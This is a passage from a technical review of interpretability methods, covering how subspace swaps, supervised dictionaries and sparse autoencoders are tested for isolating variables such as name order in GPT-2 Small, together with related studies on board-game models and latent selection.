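Whether this comparison is unfair depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who has labels and needs to change a city's country can compare the methods as they stand and use the one that works. For someone asking whether the dictionary contains a country variable, the supervised score mainly shows that there is a variable to find. A better way to measure the dictionary's contribution is to keep the labels and selection method the same and change only the coordinates. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, masks trained with the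 same labels averaged 72 per cent on neurons, 76 per cent on autoencoder latents and 86 per cent on principal components. A lack of labels can't explain why the autoencoder scored below principal components, since those are also computed without labels.

### The dispute over dormant pathways

The supervised reference needs testing as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a subspace swap can change the output in the right way without touching the variable the network uses. Suppose that states differ along a unit direction $a$, but nothing later in the network reads it. Suppose also that a second direction $b$, at right angles to $a$, would affect the output, but ordinary inputs hardly vary along it. Makelov and colleagues call $a$ disconnected and $b$ dormant. Swapping along the unit vector $v = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

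$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(a^\top(h'-h)\big)(a + b)$$

The change along $a$ has no effect, but the change along $b$ does. The swap has read the difference between the inputs from $a$ and written it into $b$.

The toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third neuron carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. The base input has $x = 1$ and the second input has $x = 5$. Swapping the third neuron's value from the second input into the base state changes the output to 5, as it should. Swapping the component along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead produces the state $(3, 2, 1)$, which also gives an output of 5.

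They looked for the same effect when GPT-2 Small completes sentences about Mary and John, where the variable was the order of the two names. They trained DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. The residual stream has no such subspace, so there they removed the part of the direction that three attention heads known to copy the name do not read.

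Each cell below gives the average drop in the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, followed by the share of answers that flipped.

| What the edit swaps | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7%; 4.2% | 140.7%; 74.8% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5%; 0.2% | 127.5%; 63.1% |
| Whole state | −8%; 0% | 123.6%; 54.8% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole MLP state, which includes everything the direction contains, slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They concede that the MLP might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely in layer after layer. They recommend running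 DAS on the residual stream and looking beyond the final output when checking the results.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that inputs naturally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a good feature may have a disconnected part. When they apply the check to the third neuron of the toy network, removing the disconnected part changes the direction $(0,0,1)$ to $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and the swap yields 1.8 instead of 5. The direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct therefore fails the check.

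This counterexample depends on the length of the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define the check as a swap along a direction, which requires a vector of length one, while Wu and colleagues leave it at about 0.45. They expect rescaling to make the failure worse, but it restores the output to 5. But the dormant-pathway direction then passes too, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden state and both shortened vectors point along it. A network this small can't show whether the check separates good directions from bad ones.

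Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS to change facts in GPT-2 XL, using a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may work only for the pair it was trained on, and that it only has to return the other answer. This is a good reason to discount the factual experiment, but it doesn't apply to the name-order experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

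For the name-order task, Wu and colleagues regard flipping 4 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. They add that the log-odds measure can exaggerate effects, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50 per cent reduction. But GPT-2 Small starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name, and cutting the log-odds by 46.7 per cent lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1. The MLP direction therefore has a substantial effect, even if it rarely changes the answer.

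The two groups agree about the residual stream after layer 8, where Wu and colleagues' own DAS direction flipped 70 per cent of answers. Wu and colleagues also found that the layer's attention block reached 48 per cent, although none of its heads scored above zero alone. A reference trained on a single head could therefore miss a variable that several heads carry together.

RAVEL's references all come from the residual stream, where dormant pathways are less of a concern. The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues found are a separate danger. Their output direction is active on ordinary inputs, so a check for dormant directions would not reveal them.

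### Why non-linear maps prove too much

If a linear subspace doesn't capture a variable, a researcher might replace the rotation with a more flexible invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm if the map is unrestricted and some fairly mild assumptions hold. The main ones are that different inputs produce different hidden states and that the hidden states can produce every possible output.

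The reason is easiest to see in an untrained network. Each sentence still puts the network in a different state, so the state identifies the sentence. A sufficiently flexible map can work out the order of the names from that state and put it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can choose a state that happens to make the network give the expected answer. The map has then done the task itself, and the network has supplied only a distinct state for each sentence and a way to produce each answer.

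Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. On the name-completion task, their non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy in randomly initialised language models. They also aligned the task's algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Linear DAS can also do this, but to a much lesser extent. Geiger and colleagues ran it on random networks with 16 inputs that performed at chance on a task about whether pairs of objects match. DAS did no better than chance in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. Running the same method on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a useful control for both linear and non-linear references.

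Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow the map in exchange for accuracy. But they found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as the language models trained, so its complexity is somewhat informative about the network even when the score is not. A linear reference is the closer comparison for a sparse autoencoder, because swapping latents also moves the state along fixed directions. A non-linear reference might score higher by computing the variable itself, and a dictionary should not be penalized for failing to match that.

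## Supervised dictionaries for a known circuit: the name-completion task

Makelov and colleagues evaluate sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small using a supervised dictionary as the reference. To build it, they label every sentence and average the network's internal states by label, which gives one direction for each value of each attribute. Unlike distributed alignment search, this procedure never runs the network on an edited state. The same tests apply to the supervised dictionary and the sparse autoencoder because both describe each state as a sum of directions from a list.

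The study was released as a preprint in May 2024 and revised for the ICLR conference in 2025. The two versions differ in their conclusions about how well autoencoders compare with supervised dictionaries.

### How GPT-2 Small finds the missing name

In the incomplete sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object. Researchers call the task of supplying the missing name indirect object identification. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

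Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which attention heads in GPT-2 Small carry out this rule. At each token, a head forms a query and compares it with a key at every earlier token. It then copies in information, called values, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best. To find the heads that matter, they replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and traced the effects backwards from the network's answer. They found 26 heads, most of which play one of three roles:

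- Duplicate token heads, with help from a group called induction heads, act at the second "John". They locate the first "John" and pass on its position.
- S-inhibition heads act at the final "to". They collect this information from the second "John" and use it to turn the next group's attention away from John.
- Name mover heads also act at "to". They attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

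The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for its position in the sentence. Both affect the answer, but the position signal has the larger effect.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated name. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. When they replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with average values, 87 per cent of the difference remained. The circuit is still incomplete. Removing all the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. A search for gaps also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network very differently.

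In Makelov and colleagues' sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one about 99 per cent of the time, but output it only about 91 per cent of the time, because a third word was sometimes more likely than both. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task to study the network's mistakes, reports 79.7 per cent accuracy on a different set of prompts.

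### A dictionary built from averages

The circuit suggests three attributes: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and the order in which the two names first appear. Makelov and colleagues assume that a state $h$ is roughly the average state $\bar h$ plus one vector for each attribute. For the sentence about Mary and John,

$$h \approx \bar h + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{IO first}}$$

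where IO stands for the indirect object and S for the subject. To find the vector for Mary as indirect object, they average the states from all sentences in which she has that role and subtract the overall average:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \bar h$$

Each vector always enters the sum at full size, whereas a latent can be more or less active. A fixed size is reasonable for names, which are either present or absent.

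They used 20,000 sentences to compute separate dictionaries for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the circuit's heads. Each of these states has 64 dimensions and each dictionary has roughly 500 vectors, so the supervised dictionaries also have many more directions than dimensions.

Replacing a name takes one subtraction and one addition. Suppose the sentence is "When Mary and Paul went to the store, Paul gave a book to", and the aim is to replace Mary with John:

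$$h_{\text{new}} = h - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{John}}$$

As an invented example, suppose each state has only two numbers. If the overall average is $(2,1)$, the average for Mary is $(5,1)$ and the average for John is $(2,5)$, then the vectors for Mary and John are $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$. Subtracting the first and adding the second turns a state of $(5.2, 0.7)$ into $(2.2, 4.7)$. The original state differed from Mary's average by $(0.2, -0.3)$, and the new one differs from John's average by the same amount. That difference contains everything else in the state, including the subject and the order, so the edit does not change them.

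Simple averages work only if the attributes vary independently. Suppose Mary came first in 90 per cent of her sentences, while indirect objects in general came first in half of them. Her vector would then include 0.4 times the difference between the two order vectors, and subtracting it would disturb the order as well as the name. For such data, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares:

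$$\min_u \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} \big\lVert h(p) - \bar h - u_{\text{IO}(p)} - u_{\text{S}(p)} - u_{\text{order}(p)} \big\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the $N$ sentences $p$. In the solution, each vector is the average of what remains after subtracting the vectors for the other attributes. This also avoids counting the same difference more than once when attributes are redundant, as simple averages would. The attributes in the paper's sentences were independent by design, so simple averages were enough. With enough data, an average-based vector approaches zero if a linear probe can't detect the attribute at that site.

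Unlike distributed alignment search, a supervised dictionary can insert only the names in its training sentences.

### Which heads to edit

Editing one name mover might have little effect, because the other name movers and their backups would still copy the original name. Makelov and colleagues therefore edit whole groups of heads that do the same job:

| Heads | Token | State edited | Attributes that should matter |
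|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token and induction heads | Second "John" | Outputs | Subject, order |
| S-inhibition heads | Second "John" | Values | Subject, order |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | Outputs | Subject, order |
| Name movers and backups | "to" | Outputs | Indirect object |

They also edit the name movers' queries, which carry the signal to avoid John, alone and together with the keys. Changing the subject and order in both the queries and the keys should do little harm, because the new query would still match the new key and attention would still turn away from the subject.

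They prepare the edited states for all the heads in a group and insert them together. Editing the heads one after another caused problems, because an edit in layer 9 also changes the input to layer 10, where the same edit may no longer be appropriate.

### Sufficiency and necessity

The first test checks whether a dictionary's reconstructions contain what the network needs for the task. It uses no attribute labels and treats the reconstruction $\hat h$ as a whole. To measure sufficiency, Makelov and colleagues replace the state with its reconstruction and divide the resulting average logit difference, $L_{\hat h}$, by its normal value, $L$:

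$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{L_{\hat h}}{L}$$

To measure necessity, they remove the reconstruction and keep only the average state and the reconstruction error, $\bar h + (h - \hat h)$. Call the resulting logit difference $L_{\text{error}}$, and let $L_{\text{mean}}$ be the logit difference when the average state alone takes the place of $h$. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L_{\text{error}} - L_{\text{mean}}|}{|L - L_{\text{mean}}|}$$

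If the error contains nothing useful, adding it to the average state makes no difference and the necessity score is 1. With invented values of 3.3 for $L$, 0.3 for $L_{\text{mean}}$ and 0.6 for $L_{\text{error}}$, the score is 0.9. The test uses the average instead of zero because the average keeps what all the sentences share, such as their grammar.

The sufficiency score can be too high at a site that has little effect on the task. If the average state alone gave a logit difference of 2.6, a dictionary that always returned the average would score 0.79.

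Even perfect scores on both measures wouldn't show that a dictionary separates the attributes. The 216 names and two orders allow about 93,000 combinations. A dictionary with a latent for every combination could reconstruct the relevant part of each state exactly, but changing one name would mean replacing the latent that encodes both names and their order.

### Changing one attribute with a few latents

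The second test measures control. Let $h_s$ be the state for the original sentence and $h_t$ the state for the same sentence with one attribute changed. The autoencoder describes $h_s$ with a set $S$ of active latents, with activations $\alpha_i$, and $h_t$ with a set $T$, with activations $\beta_i$. The researcher may remove some latents $R$ from the first set and add some latents $A$ from the second, up to $k$ in total:

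$$\min_{R \subset S,\; A \subset T,\; |R \cup A| \le k} \Big\lVert h_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i d_i - h_t \Big\rVert^2$$

The edit starts from the true state, so it leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. With $k = 2$, the researcher can remove one latent and add one, just as a supervised edit removes one vector and adds another.

Finding the best combination is too slow in general, so Makelov and colleagues use a greedy search. It tries every pair of one latent to remove and one to add, keeps the pair that brings the state closest to $h_t$, and repeats until it reaches the limit. Edit accuracy is the share of edits after which the network gives the same next word as with $h_t$.

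This score needs a no-edit baseline. When the attribute is the subject, the unedited network often gives the same word as the network with $h_t$, so high edit accuracy is weak evidence that the edit worked.

Edit accuracy also says little about isolation. Unlike the pairs of cities in RAVEL, $h_s$ and $h_t$ differ in only one attribute, so copying the whole of $h_t$ gives a perfect score. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the original description an edit removes. The weight of latent $i$ is

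$$w_i = \frac{(\alpha_i d_i)^\top(\hat h_s - b_{\text{dec}})}{\lVert \hat h_s - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert^2}$$

where $b_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder's constant term. The weights of the active latents add up to 1. If two latents contribute $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, their weights are 0.36 and 0.64. Counting latents alone would miss the problem with the dictionary of 93,000 combinations, which needs to swap only one latent but loses a weight of 1 in doing so. Makelov and colleagues compare the removed weight with that of the supervised edit, because changing a name should remove some of the description.

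As a further check on the supervised edits, they trained linear probes for all three attributes. After an edit, the probes usually detected the new value of the edited attribute and the old values of the other two.

### Dictionaries that divide the task differently

The greedy search can choose different latents for every sentence, and it doesn't use their labels. Makelov and colleagues designed it this way because a useful dictionary doesn't need one latent for each name. It might describe Mary with a large vector for female names and a small correction for Mary. Together, these could add up to the supervised vector for Mary even if neither looked much like it.

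A dictionary could also share latents between names. Suppose four names stand in a circle, with one latent for each neighbouring pair:

| Name | Active latents |
|---|---|
| Mary | Anna/Mary, Mary/John |
| John | Mary/John, John/Paul |
| Paul | John/Paul, Paul/Anna |
| Anna | Paul/Anna, Anna/Mary |

Replacing Mary with John requires removing one latent and adding another, since the Mary/John latent can stay on. Replacing Mary with Paul requires removing two latents and adding two. These latents separate names from order, even though none of them stands for a single name. Makelov and colleagues think their autoencoders learned something closer to this arrangement than to the others they considered.

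The choice of $k$ therefore still favours some dictionaries over others. At $k = 2$, the dictionary in the table would fail to replace Mary with Paul. This doesn't seem to explain why standard ReLU autoencoders gave poor control, though, because allowing four or six changes improved their results only slightly.

The search also gives the autoencoder an advantage over the supervised dictionary, because it uses the target state $h_t$ to choose latents and copies their activations from it, while the supervised edit uses only averages computed beforehand. A good result shows that the autoencoder's dictionary can express the change with a few latents, but a researcher without $h_t$ might not know which ones to use.

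### Matching latents to labels

The third test checks whether a person can understand the latents in terms of the known attributes. Makelov and colleagues compare the sentences that activate a latent with the sentences that have some property, such as Mary being the indirect object. Precision is the share of the activating sentences that have the property, and recall is the share of sentences with the property that activate the latent. The F1 score combines them:

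$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The Mary/John latent from the circle would be active for every sentence with Mary as the indirect object, but just as often for sentences with John. As a detector of Mary, it would have recall 1, precision 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. To avoid underrating such latents, Makelov and colleagues also try combined labels, such as "Mary or John" or "Mary, in first position". They usually require an F1 score above 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67. A lower threshold could be misleading, because a latent that is always on also scores 0.67 as a detector of sentences with the indirect object first.

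The F1 score ignores the size of the activations, so a latent that is weakly active everywhere but strongly active for Mary would score badly despite carrying clear information about her.

Researchers can then test whether well-labelled latents have the effects their labels suggest. One version of the control test removes the latents with the highest F1 scores for the old value and adds those with the highest scores for the new one. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues copied only the latents above a chosen F1 score from a second sentence into the name movers' outputs. With a threshold of 0.6, the network mostly switched to the new name, but thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8 worked much less well. Keeping the latents above 0.8 fixed was still enough to make the network give the original name, even when all the others were copied from the second sentence.

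A supervised dictionary passes the F1 test by construction, so Makelov and colleagues used a harder test. An attention score is proportional to the dot product of a query and a key. The query and key are each approximately the sum of an average and three attribute vectors, so the score splits into 16 terms. Most terms were close to zero in the name movers, and most of the large ones fitted Wang and colleagues' account. The exception was a name mover in layer 10, which also turned attention away from the indirect object and used the names' order to tell them apart. This head was picking up the indirect object's name, which the name movers in layer 9 had already passed on. The original analysis had missed this mechanism, so finding it is good evidence that the supervised vectors describe the network's computation and don't just sort its states by label.

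### What the autoencoders could control

In the preprint, Makelov and colleagues reported that supervised edits matched the correct patch more than 80 per cent of the time wherever the comparison was informative. They concluded that sparse autoencoders found interpretable features but controlled the network less well. In the ICLR version, Makelov and colleagues called some autoencoders competitive with the supervised dictionary. The main reason for the change is that they tested newer designs:

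| Autoencoder | Training text | Control compared with the supervised dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | Task sentences | Markedly worse |
| Gated | Task sentences | Competitive at $k=2$ |
| TopK | Task sentences | Competitive at $k=2$, and the best of the three |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | General web text | Much worse, often needing 32 or more changed latents |

Editing up to six latents in the preprint's ReLU autoencoders could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object. Edits failed to change the subject in the name movers' queries, where the autoencoders had learned few latents for individual subjects. The most successful edits removed more weight than the supervised edits but did not replace the whole description. They also did much better than a control with random directions.

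For the ICLR version, Makelov and colleagues trained gated and TopK autoencoders and took more care to choose ones suited to control. The results were best when the greedy search could use any active latent, and somewhat weaker when it had to follow the F1 labels. This is the strongest evidence in the study that an autoencoder can separate known variables without labels. But the TopK autoencoders had two advantages that someone training a general-purpose autoencoder would not have. Makelov and colleagues set them to use three latents for each state because the supervised dictionary uses three vectors, and trained them on sentences from a few fixed templates, in which little varied apart from the names, their order, the place and the object.

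The autoencoders trained on general web text, which are closer to the ones researchers usually want to use, did far worse. In the preprint, even changing 32 latents sometimes failed. The removed weight often approached 1, which means the edits had replaced almost the entire description. Such an edit may produce the right name, but it is no evidence that the dictionary separates the name from anything else.

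These autoencoders did contain latents that were easy to label, and they were similar in kind to the latents in the autoencoders trained on the task. One latent in a name mover's output seemed to respond to names beginning with E, and on ordinary web text it was active just before words beginning with E. The label was only approximate, since just 12 of the latent's 23 listed names begin with E, and the others include Andrew and Keith. Such latents can reveal a lot about what a head does without providing an easy way to replace one name with another.

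It is less clear how far the poor control reflects a general weakness of sparse autoencoders. Depending on the site, 20 to 90 per cent of the latents in the autoencoders trained on web text were almost never active, and Makelov and colleagues say more careful tuning might have improved the results. They didn't test gated or TopK autoencoders trained on web text on this task, so the study can't show how much of the improvement from these newer designs would carry over to general-purpose training.

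A smaller experiment in the ICLR version gives some indication, using a four-layer network and TopK autoencoders trained on the same children's stories. The prompt describes a child who loves an animal and a sport, and ends with "both". The network should then favour the animal and sport mentioned, and the edit should change the animal but not the sport. Swapping in the complete state from a story with a different animal made that animal the network's top choice among six in 77 per cent of cases. The supervised edit did so in 73 per cent and hardly affected the sport. Changing two to eight latents didn't reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit, so the newer design did not solve the problem here.

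In another experiment, GPT-2 Small completed sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17", where the ending should be a later year. With ReLU autoencoders trained on the task, changing only two latents was enough to match the correct patch 90 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent without an edit. The experiment tested only the starting year, so it measures control over that variable but gives little evidence about isolation.

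Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that all these tasks use rigid templates. Finding suitable attributes also takes work for every new task, although testing only a few attributes at one site reduces that work. Other researchers had already studied this circuit in detail, but most tasks and larger networks lack such detailed study.

### Larger models without a known circuit

Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated the search for sites and removed the need to train an autoencoder for every attention head. Their procedure has four steps:

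1. Make pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, and estimate how much each connection between attention heads contributes to the change in the logit difference.
2. Replace the information passing through the highest-ranked connections with average values, and keep the groups of connections where this has a large effect.
3. Build a supervised dictionary for the outputs of the heads that feed these connections, using least squares.
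4. Run the sufficiency, necessity and control tests on those outputs.

Patching every connection separately would take too long, so the first step uses an approximation called attribution patching. If a connection carries $e$ on one prompt and $e'$ on the other, the estimated effect of swapping them is

$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e)^\top \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla L(e) + \nabla L(e')\big)$$

where the gradients measure how sensitive the logit difference is to small changes in the connection. One forward and one backward pass on each prompt give estimates for all the connections.

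Unlike Makelov and colleagues, Venhoff and colleagues fit a weight for each vector of the supervised dictionary in each state, because many features come in degrees, whereas names do not. They also rescale the sufficiency score so that a dictionary scores zero if it always returns the average state.

To avoid training new autoencoders, the researchers use public ones trained on the residual stream. They argue that a good autoencoder must have directions for anything important that a head adds to the stream. They take the latents active in the residual stream, keep those whose directions align best with the head's output, and refit their sizes to reconstruct that output.

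Supervised edits succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on name completion in GPT-2 Small. Edits using the public autoencoders, which have about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, mostly failed. Even 16 edits had little effect when the target was the subject or the order. Edits using the larger autoencoder had some success on one group of sites for the indirect object.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested an induction task, in which the model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. They used GPT-2 Small, the smaller Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. Supervised edits succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in all three models, and consistently did better than the autoencoders. For Gemma, the clearest results came from one group of sites for the name that the model should output:

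| Autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B | No edits | 2 edits | 16 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 16,000 latents | 0% | About 5% | 40–50% for both sizes |
| About 65,000 latents | 0% | 25% | 40–50% for both sizes |

The larger dictionary therefore seems to have latents that match individual names more closely, though each size still falls well short of the supervised result. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the prompts used only ten names, compared with 216 in the earlier study.

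Venhoff and colleagues note that their method depends on how well attribution patching finds the relevant sites. The supervised dictionary's success suggests that attribution patching found usable ones. Applying a residual-stream autoencoder to the output of a single head is a harder problem. The encoder never processes that output by itself, and refitting the latents gives them sizes that the autoencoder didn't produce. Venhoff and colleagues support this projection by noting that their results resemble those of Makelov and colleagues, who trained autoencoders directly on the heads. But the autoencoders did badly in both studies, and a faulty projection would also produce bad results. Editing the residual stream itself, where these autoencoders were trained, would test the dictionary's quality separately from the projection's.

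## Selecting dictionary features and writing the edit back

An autoencoder trained without labels gives no indication of which latents stand for country. The researcher needs a rule for picking a few of them out of thousands, and the same dictionary can pass or fail depending on the rule. Makelov and colleagues' newer autoencoders, for example, controlled the answer best when a search could use any active latent, and less well when it had to follow the latents' labels. The main rules need different kinds of supervision:

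| Rule | What it needs besides the dictionary | Does it run the network on edited states? |
|---|---|---|
| Direction: take the latent that points most nearly the right way | A known direction for the variable | No |
| Activity: take the latent that is active on the right inputs | Labelled inputs | No |
| Sparse classifier: take the latents that together predict the label | Labelled inputs | No |
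| Trained mask: take the latents whose swap gives the expected answer | Pairs of inputs with expected answers | Yes |
| Fresh choice: take the latents that bring each state closest to its target | A target state for every edit | No |

### Matching by direction

A researcher who already has a direction for the variable can look for the latent with the highest cosine similarity to it. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if the absolute value of the cosine exceeds a threshold such as 0.90.

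This comparison uses only the decoder, but the encoder determines when a latent is active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Abdessalem Bal measured how often the decoder comparison and the latent's activity disagree. The test network compresses 32 artificial features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. An input contains only 1.6 features on average. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders on the network's states, one using four latents per state and the other 13. The 13-latent autoencoder is deliberately degraded, although its reconstruction error was about 30 times lower.

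Bal presented each of the 22 features alone, 500 times, and checked whether the closest latent was ever active. A latent that never fires is causally inert, because setting it to zero changes nothing. In the degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 closest latents (77 per cent) were inert, compared with two of 22 (9 per cent) in the well-trained one. The 77 per cent is a share of all 22 closest latents, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of features that passed the 0.90 threshold. The paper identifies only one of the 17 as passing. In a later rerun with tighter control of randomness, 18 features passed in the degraded autoencoder and three of them (17 per cent) were inert. In the well-trained autoencoder, two of 22 were again inert.

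Those two inert matches had cosines above 0.999. The network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one axis, and the autoencoder had learned a single latent for each such axis. Since latent activations can't be negative, the latent fires for only one feature of the pair, but the absolute value of the cosine matches it to both. An interchange intervention can't transfer the second feature through this latent, because the activation is zero whether or not that feature is present. Setting the latent to a negative value did produce the missing feature, with very little effect on the others, so the direction can still be used for steering.

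Keeping the sign of the cosine reveals these pairs, and running the encoder on a few hundred examples catches the other inert latents with very little compute. The rates come from one tiny network and may not carry over to language models. Bal also tested a public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, estimating each direction from eight prompts with the concept and eight without it. Only seven concepts passed even a threshold of 0.5, and one of those matches was inert. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal leaves open whether the latent responds to all of them or the estimated directions are inaccurate. Poor estimates are a likely explanation, given so few prompts per concept.

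### Matching by activity: the board-game tests

A researcher with labelled inputs can choose latents by precision, recall or F1 score, which avoids latents that never fire. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, applied this idea to board games, where a program can label every position. They used two small language models trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random Othello games. The lists never show the board, but linear probes can read it almost perfectly from the models' internal states. The chess board gives 768 known variables, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and the Othello board gives 128.

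Coverage measures how well single latents detect these variables. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For each variable $g$ in the set $G$, the score takes the best F1 that any latent $i$ achieves at any threshold, and then averages over the variables:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\; \max_{i,\,t}\; F_1(i, t; g)$$

Board reconstruction allows several latents to share the work. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues find every latent that detects a variable with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a piece is on a square if any of the latents for that piece and square is on, and compute the F1 score for the whole board. The best scores were:

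| What reads the board | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An appendix to the same paper gives lower chess scores for the trained network, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. In both sets of scores, reconstruction is well above coverage. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to latents that detect combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions, and one latent fires in the 50 with a pawn on e4 while another fires in the 50 without. As a detector of the knight, each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so the dictionary's coverage score for the knight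 is only 0.67. Its reconstruction score is 1, because the two latents together detect the knight in all 100 positions.

The lower score is the better guide for an intervention. Swapping the first latent would move the pawn along with the knight, so a dictionary could reconstruct every board perfectly and still fail to isolate a single piece. The study measured only detection, not how an edit would affect the networks' moves.

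High scores can also come from information unrelated to the board. Early in a game, most pieces are still on their starting squares, so a token's position in the move list is enough to guess much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares from the chess score. An autoencoder trained after the network's first layer, where probes find very little board information, scored 0.01 on reconstruction with these pieces excluded and 0.52 with them included.

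Autoencoders can also detect some other chess variables in an untrained network. For whether the player to move still had a queen, an autoencoder's F1 was 0.95 on the untrained network and 0.97 on the trained one. For whether that player was in check, F1 was 0 on the untrained network and 1 on the trained one. The check result is therefore good evidence that the dictionary found something the network had learned, but the queen result is poor evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, found no equivalent of the starting-square control in the language-model benchmarks it examined. A comparable control for cities might exclude those whose country can be guessed from the spelling of their names.

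Low scores should also be compared with those of linear probes. The best latents detected forks and pins, two chess tactics, with F1 scores of 0.38 and 0.33, but even linear probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67. The network may not represent these tactics in a form that any linear direction could capture.

### Ranking with a classifier or a gradient

For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from all the latents at once. An L1 penalty drives most of the classifier's weights to zero, and the latents whose weights stay above a small threshold become the feature for that attribute. Unlike a search for the best single latent, this method can find a group of latents that identifies an attribute, such as country, only in combination.

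However, a classifier can work without redundant latents. If two latents both indicate France, it may use only one, and the swap will then leave the other at its Paris value. The size of the selected group also matters, since larger features generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The best penalty for the autoencoder varied by attribute, so setting the selection rule well requires some interventions, even though the rule seems to need only labels.

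A classifier can also select latents that the network doesn't use. Suppose latents 1 and 2 always have the same activation, and the network's output is twice the activation of latent 2. A regression of the output on latent 1 alone gives a slope of 2, but setting latent 1 to zero doesn't change the output.

Guo and colleagues show how large such errors can be in language models. For latents chosen by the size of their regression coefficients, the coefficients were typically more than 100 times the effects of small edits along the latents' directions. As an alternative, they estimate the effect of an edit from the network's gradient. If the edit adds $\Delta(h)$ to the state $h$, and $F$ is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer, the estimate is

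$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)^\top \nabla F(h)\big]$$

which takes one backward pass per prompt. They prove that the gap between the regression's prediction and $\alpha$ is exactly the sum of three terms. One arises because the output may curve, so that its slope across prompts differs from its sensitivity at each prompt. Another arises when the latent varies together with directions that the edit leaves alone, as in the example of the two latents. The last arises when the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts, which can happen when a latent fires only rarely.

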